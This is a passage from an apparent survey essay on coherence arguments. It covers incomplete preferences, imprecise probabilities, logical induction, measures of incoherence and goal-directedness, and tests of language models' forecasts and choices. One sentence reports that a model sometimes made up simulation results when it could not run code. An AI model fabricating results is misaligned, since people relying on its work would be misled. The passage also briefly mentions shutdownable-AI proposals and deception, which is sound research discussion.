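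The rule therefore still excludes some choices, such as taking the $4 when A and B are also available. No probability makes the $4 the best option, and tossing a coin between A and B would do better on average. *Decision Analysis with Indeterminate or Incoherent Probabilities* (Nau 1989) gives an example with six options and three states, in which one option pays 3, 0 and 0 in the respective states. None of the other options dominates it, but a random mixture of three of them has expected payoffs of 3.05, 0.06 and 0.06. As with Wald's theorem, if an option isn't best for any probability, some mixture does better.

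The rule is harder to apply to a log. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) gives an algorithm that takes a finite list of choices and rejections and computes what else the agent must reject. But a log records only what the agent took. If the agent took A when C was also available, it may have found C just as acceptable.

### Gaps in a sequence of choices

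Incomplete rankings of prizes cause trouble when choices come one after another. The person in EJT's example, who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a wedding album, may lose a dollar by swapping the egg for the album and back. Swapping only for something you strictly prefer avoids this loss, but it can also make you miss a gain. Suppose you have the egg, and can swap it for the album and then swap the album for the egg and a dollar. You don't strictly prefer the album to the egg, so you refuse the first swap and never get the dollar. Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, conclude that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies, because the agent could do better by its original preferences if it committed to a more complete set.

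Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) shows that a different rule avoids both problems. The rule starts from a principle in Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). You first reject every option you consider worse than another available one, then anything you consider exactly as good as an option you have rejected. For example, you might reject the egg because you could have the egg and a dollar. If you think a vase is exactly as good as the egg, you then reject the vase too, even if you can't compare it with the egg and a dollar.

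Petersen applies this principle to whole plans and adds a condition about the past. If several plans are acceptable now, you may not choose one that was unacceptable earlier when another was acceptable all along. In EJT's example, this has the same effect as his policy. If you have given up the egg and a dollar, you keep the album, because the egg alone was unacceptable at the start and the album wasn't. In the other example, you know from the start that you could end up with the egg and a dollar, which rules out keeping the egg alone. So you make the first swap, and then you may keep the album or swap again.

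Someone following the rule must remember what was possible earlier, or at least which plans were acceptable. If they are holding the album and have forgotten that they had the dollar, they can't tell that the second swap completes a loss. An onlooker needs the same information, because two agents with the same preferences and offers may have to choose differently if they started with different things.

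Petersen proves that agents who follow the rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when chance events occur along the way. The proof assumes that their preferences stay the same and contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, much as GARP requires of purchases. It also assumes that the agents know which choices may come up and have exact probabilities for the chance events. So the theorem applies to incomplete rankings of prizes but not to imprecise beliefs.

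When offers are unforeseen, the rule can settle some choices between options you can't rank. If you choose the album over the egg and a dollar, and then unexpectedly get the chance to swap it for the egg alone, the version of the rule for such surprises requires you to keep the album. Petersen shows that this has a limit. If the options fall into groups so that you can compare any two in the same group but none in different groups, the best option in each group remains open to you however many surprises you get.

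A commenter objected that such an agent acts as though its preferences were complete as soon as it picks a plan. EJT had met a similar objection. The commenter was interested in Thornley's proposal for AI systems that let people shut them down, which relies on gaps in the system's preferences, and thought that what the system does matters more than what it would have found acceptable. Petersen replied that someone offered the egg, the egg and a dollar, or the album may take the album today and the egg and a dollar tomorrow, which no strict preference would explain. Both points seem right. An onlooker won't see the gap in a single run. But if we can restore a program to the moment before its choice and run it again, it may choose differently. If it still sometimes takes the album after we add another dollar to the egg, it isn't merely indifferent.

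Incomplete preferences also conflict with a plausible principle about risk. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. Both boxes give you an even chance of each prize, but the left one also gives you a dollar, so it seems you must prefer it. Yet however the coin lands, one box will hold the egg and the other the album, and you don't consider the contents of the right box worse. Defenders of incomplete preferences therefore have to give up either judging gambles by their overall chances or judging them state by state, a conflict that Francis and Gustafsson (2025) examine in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*.

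### Paying to avoid information

The best-known objection to imprecise beliefs is that an observation can make them less precise whatever its result, an effect called dilation. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) introduces it with two tosses of a coin. Suppose you know that each toss has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, but the tosses may be linked in some unknown way. The probability q that both land heads could then be anything from 0 to 1/2. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the second is 2q, and if it lands tails, it is 1 − 2q. Either way, your probability of heads on the second toss changes from exactly 1/2 to anything from 0 to 1.

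Imprecise beliefs can lead you to pay to remain ignorant. Suppose someone offers you a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if the second toss lands heads. Before the first toss, you value the ticket at exactly 50 cents and would buy it. But if you judge each option by its lowest expected payoff, you will refuse the ticket after seeing the first toss, whichever way it lands. You would therefore pay up to 10 cents not to look. By contrast, someone who has exact credences, updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free information.

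One reply is that dilation is the right response to evidence whose meaning you don't know. De Cooman and Zaffalon describe a medical test that is never wrong, for a disease that 1% of people have. Your result has gone missing. If the laboratory loses results at random, you are still 99% likely to be healthy, but if it loses only positive results, you certainly have the disease. They argue that if you don't know how results go missing, your probability of being healthy could be anything from 0 to 1.

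That may justify the belief, but you still have to decide about the ticket. Under Levi's rule, both buying and refusing are admissible after the first toss, so you don't have to pay to stay ignorant. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, prefer theories of this kind, which permit people to avoid free evidence but don't require them to. But someone who refuses the ticket after heads, and would also have refused it after tails, has followed a plan that is 10 cents worse than always buying, whatever the value of q. To avoid this, they have to remember how the plans compared before the toss, or resolve in advance to buy the ticket and stick to it.

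An agent with imprecise beliefs may also lose money because it learns slowly. In *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) simulated agents betting on a coin of unknown bias. Each test had 1,000 bets, and the agents observed four new tosses before each bet. Suppose 8 of the first 9 tosses have landed heads and a $1 ticket on heads costs 70 cents. The agent with a single uniform prior has a credence of 0.82 in heads and buys the ticket. The imprecise agent's credence ranges from 0.08 to 0.98. It gives each bet's best case three times the weight of its worst case, so it prefers to sell the ticket, which is a mistake if the true probability of heads is 0.9. Over many tests, the imprecise agent did about as well as the precise one when the coin was only moderately biased, but did worse when the bias was extreme.

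This result depends on which priors are in the set. New tosses changed the extreme priors about as little as they would change the beliefs of someone who had already seen a hundred tosses, and Peden and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower set would do better. But they argue that it would also be worse at representing ignorance, which was the reason for using a set. An agent that starts with every possible prior never learns. After a hundred heads in a row, its probability of heads on the next toss still ranges from 0 to 1.

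### Worst cases over sets of environments

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, makes the worst-case rule the basis of a theory of learning agents. An ordinary Bayesian agent has one prior over complete descriptions of its environment and maximises expected utility. An infra-Bayesian agent instead has a set of probability distributions over environments, and chooses the policy whose lowest expected utility across that set is highest. A hypothesis can then describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified, which suits an agent too small to contain a full model of its surroundings.

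For example, the Berkeley passenger needs the taxi's chance of arriving to be above 0.6. If they know only that it is between 0.5 and 0.9, the worst case is 0.5, so they stay. A fixed rule like this is easier to test than Levi's because it leaves fewer choices open. To avoid the problem with the coin tosses, the theory's updating rule also keeps track of what the policy would have earned if the agent had observed something else. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares such agents with ordinary ones by the same worst-case standard. An agent that performs well in the worst case may still do worse on average.

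### Agents that can't work everything out

Someone with exact credences may still not know everything that follows from their beliefs, and so may fail to give every logical truth a probability of 1. Logical induction is a standard for a reasoner that keeps improving its probabilities for mathematical statements. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats those probabilities as prices. Each day the reasoner sets a price for a share in every statement, and a share is worth $1 if the statement is true. Traders buy and sell at these prices while a separate process gradually proves theorems. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit it.

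This weakens the Dutch book test in two ways. The bookmaker's computing power is limited, and a single sure win isn't enough to fail the reasoner. If the reasoner prices one provable statement at 60 cents, a trader can make 40 cents on it, which is allowed. But if it keeps charging 60 cents for provable statements of some easily recognised kind, a trader can make 40 cents again and again. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) also explains that a computer program can meet this standard, although no program can know every logical truth.

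Logical induction is about beliefs, whereas *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard for choices. Suppose you can have either 0.6 for certain or the value of a binary digit of π (0 or 1) that is too remote for anyone to calculate. The only guidance in standard decision theory is to work out the digit. Since you can't, it seems sensible to take the 0.6.

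Their agent faces an endless series of such decisions. Each time, it makes a choice and estimates the reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its advice, and the rewards in those tests must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

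For example, suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a new digit of π and a sure payment that varies. Following the hypothesis "take the sure payment" always earns the promised amount, so the agent can't keep estimating that it will earn less than that payment. Following the hypothesis "take the digit and expect 0.49" earns about 0.5 in tests, so the agent can't keep estimating less than 0.49 either, and the same holds for promises closer to 0.5. By the first condition, the agent must earn what it estimates. If it can't predict the digits, it can do so only by almost always taking the sure payment when that payment is above 0.5 and the digit when the payment is below 0.5.

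The standard also works when the agent's environment contains a prediction of the agent. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and another pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. No agent could know all the logical facts and always choose the better option, because whichever option it chose, the other would pay more. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns from experience that the second option pays nothing when chosen, and settles on the first.

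### The long run and the next choice

We can't predict what an agent will do next from either standard. A logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on any finite number of days. Similarly, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that makes a million foolish choices loses at most a million in total reward, which doesn't affect its long-run average. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their agent need not treat the digits of π as even bets "out-of-the-box". Any record of a year's choices is therefore compatible with both standards, just as Ngo found that any finite record was compatible with some prior. We learn even less from a choice that an agent makes only once.

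An agent can meet the standard even if the wait is very long. Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build their agent by holding an auction before each decision. Hypotheses bid the reward they promise but can't bid more than their wealth. The winner pays its bid, directs the agent's choice and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which in their example is 1/(ni²) for the i-th hypothesis in round n. Suppose the first hypothesis reliably earns 0.4 and bids that much every time, while the hundredth would earn 0.5. The hundredth can't win until its allowances add up to more than 0.4, and the number of rounds this takes has more than 1,700 digits.

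Other constructions may learn faster, but the standard doesn't require them to learn by any particular time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly criticizes logical induction for giving no usable estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task. To test an agent on a finite record, we would need a limit on how much it may lose within a stated number of choices.

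## Coherence as a matter of degree

The Dutch book test shows only whether an agent is incoherent, and we can't limit the agent's losses without measuring how incoherent it is. Someone who would pay 51 cents for a $1 ticket on rain and 51 cents for one on no rain fails the test, and so does someone who would pay 90 cents for each. Almost every person or program makes some mistake of this kind, so nearly all real agents fail. Yudkowsky's claim is about processes that remove losses one after another, but the test can't show their progress, because an agent that has removed nine-tenths of its losses still fails.

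### Losses relative to the stakes

The size of the sure loss isn't a good measure by itself, because a bookmaker can multiply it by using bigger tickets. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, therefore divide it by the size of the bets. Suppose a person's price for ticket i is pᵢ, the ticket turns out to pay Xᵢ, and the person buys αᵢ of them (or sells them, if αᵢ is negative). Their total gain is

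Σ αᵢ(Xᵢ − pᵢ).

If this is negative whatever happens, the guaranteed loss G is the smallest amount they can lose. The rate of incoherence is the highest ratio of G to the combined size of the bets that a bookmaker can achieve by choosing the αs.

We can measure the size of a single bet by the ticket's face value, by the most the person can lose on it, or by the most the bookmaker can lose. We can then combine several bets by adding their sizes or by taking the largest. For the person who would pay 60 cents for tickets on both rain and no rain, the bookmaker does best by selling equal numbers of each, for a sure profit of 20 cents a pair. The rate is then one of these:

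| Size of one bet | Adding the sizes | Taking the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Face value of the ticket | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Most the person can lose | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Most the bookmaker can lose | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The choice of what to divide by can also change who counts as more incoherent. Someone who pays $1.01 for a guaranteed dollar is certain to lose one cent, which is also the most they can lose. If we divide by the most each person can lose, their rate is 1, while the person who pays 90 cents for each of the two tickets has a rate of 0.44. If we divide by face value, the rates are 0.01 and 0.4, which seems much more sensible. Schervish and colleagues also find that face value has better mathematical properties, though they know of no practical interpretation for it.

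They apply the measure to a common habit among statisticians. Suppose a quantity is either 0 or 1, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and a statistician always uses the best test that has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting 0, however accurate the measurements are. This test is best for someone whose credence in 0 is 0.76 if the measurements have a standard deviation of 1, and 0.67 if the standard deviation is 2. The instrument's accuracy is no evidence about the quantity, so the statistician in effect has two prices for the same ticket, which pays $1 if the quantity is 0. Buying at the higher price and selling at the lower loses about 9 cents. Taken separately, the two bets could lose at most 76 cents and 33 cents, or $1.09 in total, so the rate is about 8%. In general, if the two prices differ by D, the rate is D/(1 + D).

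*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) derives the same formula for agents that update badly. Here D is the largest gap, over all events, between the agent's present credence and the average credence it expects to have after the news. If the agent must be able to cover its bets, D/(1 + D) is the largest share of its wealth that a bookmaker can be sure of taking. In the earlier example of the storm and the bridge, you gave the bridge a 0.2 chance of closing. If you would move to 0.6 after a storm and update correctly otherwise, your later credences average 0.22, so D is 0.02 and a bookmaker can be sure of taking at most about 2% of your wealth.

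### Distance from the nearest coherent credences

Another measure of incoherence is how far someone would have to change their credences to make them coherent. For credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, the nearest coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, consider several ways to measure this distance, including the sum of the squared changes, which is 0.02 here. They cite a theorem that connects such distances with forecasting competitions. Suppose a forecaster's penalty for each event is the square of the error. The incoherent forecasts receive a total penalty of 0.4² + 0.6², or 0.52, whether or not it rains. The coherent ones receive 0.50, and the difference of 0.02 equals the distance.

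Some of the distances equal the betting rates. The largest single change needed here is 0.1, which is also the loss per dollar of total face value. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, prove that these two numbers are always equal. The changes add up to 0.2, which is also the loss relative to the largest ticket. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) credits the general result to a 2015 paper by De Bona and Finger. A bookmaker's profit, scaled in either of these ways, therefore measures how badly the credences fit together.

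The events can overlap, as long as we know how. Hess and Levine use the example of a forecaster who gives credences for "warm", "rainy", "warm and rainy" and "warm or rainy". Coherence then requires that

P(warm) + P(rainy) − P(warm and rainy) = P(warm or rainy).

This handles overlapping outcomes for probabilities but not for utilities, because no similar equation gives the value of a pair of gloves from the value of each glove alone.

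Measuring incoherence also helps with agents that can't work everything out. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) proposes using rates of incoherence as a guide for people who are unsure about logic and mathematics. Someone who hasn't found a proof can't avoid some incoherence, but can still try to keep it small.

### How far budgets must shrink

A shopper's purchases don't come with stated credences, so they need a different measure. The shopper who switched between apples and pears spent $10 on each of two days, when the other day's basket would have cost $8. In 1973 Afriat suggested counting a basket as revealed at least as good as another only if the other cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent. His efficiency index is the highest e at which the record satisfies GARP, or the upper limit of such values if GARP fails at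 the limit itself. For this shopper the index is 0.8, because at any higher e each basket would be revealed better than the other.

In *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, Polisson and Quah (2024) interpret the index as a measure of waste. An index of 0.8 means that, whatever well-behaved utility function the shopper has, they could have spent about 20% less on at least one day and been just as well off. It also means that, under at least one such function, they never wasted more than about 20% of a day's spending.

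The index depends on the comparison that is easiest to remove from a cycle. Suppose that on the second day apples had cost $1.68 and pears $1.63, and the shopper had bought the same things. The first day's basket would have cost only 1% less than the second day's, so ignoring differences of 1% removes the contradiction, and the index is 0.99. But the first day's purchase looks as wasteful as before. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes an alternative, the money pump index, which measures how much of the shopper's spending a trader could extract. By that index the shopper could lose 20% in the original case and still about 10% in the new one.

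In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) adapts Afriat's idea to Echenique and Saito's test of subjective expected utility. Two payments count as different only if the smaller is less than a fraction e of the larger, and the score is the highest e at which the record of choices passes the test. In the example about Saturday's weather, the person bought payments of $3 and $2 on Monday and $10 and $11 on Tuesday. The contradiction depends on both pairs of payments being different, so it disappears once we treat $10 and $11 as equal. The score is therefore 10/11, or about 0.91.

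Some of these scores can't improve as a test gets longer. Afriat's index can't rise when we add purchases, and the loss per dollar of face value can't fall when we add events. So a shopper who scores 0.95 over a thousand purchases may well be more consistent than one who scores 0.97 over three. We can compare agents fairly if they answer the same questions, but there is no score above which an agent is coherent enough in general.

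### How well a goal explains behaviour

Someone watching a robot may have no prices or stated credences to work from. If we allow any goal, Shah's construction gives one that explains the robot's behaviour perfectly. Several researchers have therefore tried to measure how much a goal explains once we penalise contrived ones.

In a reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez proposed a test based on compression, under which a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as a maximiser of expected utility. A program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts the twitching robot. A program that models the world and picks the action that best satisfies a preference for twitching makes the same predictions but is much longer, so the robot isn't goal-directed by this test. For a chess program, it may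 be easier to work out which move would help it win than to trace its code.

As with Kolmogorov complexity, the result can shift by a constant that depends on the programming language, and on a short record that constant may be larger than the difference we are trying to measure. Fernandez also suggests a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if you predict it best by modelling it as goal-directed. Shah replied that many of his relatives understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, yet there is no danger of the laptops taking over the world. Another commenter thought the definition captured something important but was hard to use, because to find out whether a planned system fits it, we would have to work out what the system will do, and then we could check directly whether it will deceive us.

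Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn a similar idea into a probability. They compare two explanations of a record. A "device" responds to its inputs according to a fixed rule, with some randomness, while an "agent" pursues a goal and sometimes makes mistakes. If the two are equally likely to begin with, then by Bayes' rule

P(agent given the record) = M(agent) / [M(agent) + M(device)],

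where M is the average probability that explanations of each type give to the observed actions.

They tested this with a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. Each possible goal is to reach one of the balloons. The possible devices choose a direction based on their last move and what is in front of them. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds in favour of a device were more than 100 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds in favour of an agent were about 900 to one. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because few devices would have got there at all.

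The results depend on which goals we allow. In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. A device explains this better if agents can never change their goals, but an agent explains it far better if they can occasionally switch. The triangle running in circles might also have looked more like an agent if "run in circles" had been on the list of goals. Orseau and colleagues consider allowing every computable goal and device, and treating those with shorter descriptions as more likely. But a device can contain a general-purpose planner, so describing an agent as a device never adds more than a fixed amount to the length of the description. They therefore suggest penalising devices that take a long time to compute.

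Dylan Xu and Richard Ngo proposed a measure for toy environments that uses typical goals instead of simple ones. They divide the probability that a policy is optimal for a randomly drawn reward function by the probability of drawing that policy at random. For example, suppose taxis are free between three cities, and a policy specifies where to go next from each city. There are 27 policies. If we draw the reward for being in each city at random, and the passenger cares about the total over a long journey, the best policy is to go straight to the city with the highest reward and stay there. Each of the three policies that do this for some city has a 1/3 probability of being optimal and a 1/27 probability of being drawn at random, so its ratio is 9. The other 24 policies have a ratio of zero.

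How we draw the rewards is arbitrary. If we instead draw a reward for each trip between a pair of cities, and the passenger cares only about the next trip, all 27 policies are equally likely to be best, so every ratio is 1. Shah's construction still provides a reward function for any policy, but it no longer gives us reason to think the policy came from an agent with a goal.

### Predicting actions from a goal

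MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. They allow for imperfect agents. For a single decision with utility function U, their model takes action d with a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of d).

When β is 0, the model chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the highest value over all β of the average of

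log(probability the model gives to the action taken) − log(1/n),

where n is the number of available actions. For several decisions, we add up the results.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a MEG of log 2, or 0.69. One that goes towards it 80% of the time has 0.19, and one that moves at random has zero. A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. If we don't know the goal, we can take the highest score over a class of utility functions.

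They also tried the measure in a small grid world with a cliff and a goal square. As they made the policy more random, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal, which made it easier to reach. Even the optimal policy now scored lower for that goal, because success was weaker evidence that the system was trying to reach it. When they didn't specify the goal, the score stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked like that of an agent that wanted only those.

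MEG depends heavily on which variables the goal can be about. If it can be about the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, by the same construction Shah used. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would therefore tell us little. If we leave out the variable the system's goal is actually about, the score may be misleadingly low. Researchers also need to be able to try other policies in the same environment, so a log of past behaviour isn't enough.

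A coherent agent can get a low score if we are wrong about what it observes. Suppose the mouse can only smell the cheese, its nose is right 80% of the time, and it always follows its nose. It scores 0.19 if we assume that it can see the cheese, but 0.69 if we treat the smell as its observation, because it is doing as well as that information allows. These measures restrict which goals can rationalise a record, but with most of them we can't distinguish an agent whose preferences conflict from one that has no goal or that we have misunderstood.

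### Language models' forecasts

Researchers have recently applied several of the betting measures to language models. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, using 100 combinations of stock and date. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of each of the 14 events these ranges can form, excluding the impossible and certain events. The events overlap, but because the ranges don't, it is clear exactly which answers are coherent. They asked each question in a separate session with no memory of the others.

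In one particularly incoherent case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two together, when it should have given their sum, 0.7833. If these probabilities are used as prices for tickets that pay $1, a trader who buys a ticket on each range and sells one on the combined range makes 3.3 cents whatever the outcome, or about 1.1% of the three tickets' total face value.

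The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of total face value for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation only roughly. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model even though the others included much newer ones, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

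The coherence of GPT-OSS-120B depended heavily on the prompt. The model was less coherent when the questions linked two stocks or several days, and when the prompt contained irrelevant remarks, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The remarks with the largest effects raised its incoherence about tenfold. Telling the model how often past returns had landed in each range made it more coherent, but instructing it to count them itself made it less so. Asking all 14 questions together almost eliminated the incoherence.

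Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same difference between separate and joint questions. They gave three models 30 sets of related forecasting questions, testing three rules:

- The same event must get the same probability however one describes it.
- The probabilities of exclusive events that cover every possibility must sum to 1.
- An event can't be more probable than another that includes it.

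In separate chats, the models broke most of these rules in more than half of cases. In a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one out of 30. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but don't keep the same set of beliefs from one chat to the next.

Whether to call this incoherence depends on what we count as the agent. If each chat is a separate agent, the chats resemble Ann and Bob, who disagreed about rain without either being incoherent. But a company that acts on the answers from all its chats can still be guaranteed to lose money, as Ann and Bob's employer would be.

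### Do the models follow Bayes' rule?

Filbry and colleagues also used two games to test how models change their beliefs. In one, the model asks yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. The researchers compare its final credences with those it should have, given its own judgements about how well each answer fits each animal, which tests whether its beliefs fit together, even if they are false. They scale the credences to sum to 1, which makes sense only if no two animals on the list overlap, as "dog" and "poodle" do. In the other game, the model must identify an invented protein from the results of experiments. The eight protein classes are mutually exclusive, and the model is told the starting probabilities and how likely each result is for each class, so only one set of final credences is correct.

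Each game had 40 runs. Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models did badly, and their credence in the truth ended up more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian. With reasoning, the three models that supported it did much better. In the simpler version of the protein game, they came close to the exact answer, and most of their remaining errors were arithmetic.

A harder version of the game has no exact formula and requires simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation, but sometimes made up the results when it could not run code. When it could run code, it matched the ideal Bayesian. Performance on the test therefore depends on whether the model can run code as well as on its coherence.

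### Language models' choices

The earliest scores for choices came from Afriat's index. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods, 25 times in each of four settings. Each choice was a complete basket, so the outcomes were exclusive. Andrews reports that the average index was above 0.997 in every setting, higher than for human subjects in similar experiments. That means the worst purchase wasted about 0.3% of the budget on average. He cautions that tests with more goods and more budgets may be harder to pass, and that another study found many more violations when researchers gave the models expert roles.

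Other studies test whether models satisfy the VNM axioms. According to Andrews, *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models mostly satisfied the expected-utility axioms, though some of their goals were unappealing. Ajayi and colleagues (2026) then found substantial incoherence in stress tests, and Andrews considers the strength of the original finding contested. Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the axioms, but fewer when models did more reasoning. They also found that models avoided options with unknown probabilities, as people did when answering Ellsberg's questions.

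Such tests need mutually exclusive outcomes. If the model must choose between "a new hospital opens" and "a sick child recovers", it has to guess whether the hospital might cure the child. If it guesses differently when the hospital is paired with another option, its preferences may seem inconsistent even though only its interpretation of the outcomes has changed.

Separate tests of beliefs and preferences also can't show whether a model acts on the probabilities it states. Yamin and colleagues (2026) asked models for probabilities during decision tasks and, Andrews reports, found that these often didn't fully explain the models' choices. This weakens the case for treating stated probabilities as an agent's beliefs, though a user who relies on them still has reason to want them coherent. Echenique and Saito's test would avoid the problem by inferring beliefs from choices alone, but in August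 2026 Andrews knew of no one who had applied it to a language model.

### Varying from run to run

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele and colleagues use "incoherence" in another sense, based on how much a model's results vary when it attempts the same task repeatedly. Measuring it doesn't require a list of exclusive outcomes for the model to rank, because the researchers compare the results of whole runs.

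A model's beliefs can be exploitable without varying. If it always gives a probability of 0.6 to both rain and no rain, a bookmaker can exploit it every time. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer on all five attempts at 95% of the questions, so averaging its answers made it only slightly more coherent. Conversely, the absent-minded driver does best by randomising, so two of his journeys may differ even though he has made no mistake. Yudkowsky claimed that we can't predict a capable agent's coherence violations in advance, and a mistake that a model repeats on every run is a clearer counterexample than one it makes only on some runs.

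### Training for coherence

Andrews proposes using the graded measures in training, by penalising a model for sure losses or for a low efficiency index. Calculating these penalties doesn't require knowing the right answers, but the penalties don't make the model's beliefs accurate or its goals good. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent.

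If developers train models this way, high scores will be poor evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that pressure to succeed at *other* things removes incoherence. A better test is to train a model for something else and see whether it becomes more coherent. Andrews cites one such result, by Chandak and colleagues (2025), who used reinforcement learning to reward models for forecasting real events correctly. The models' forecasts became harder to exploit with bets, although the training didn't directly reward consistency.
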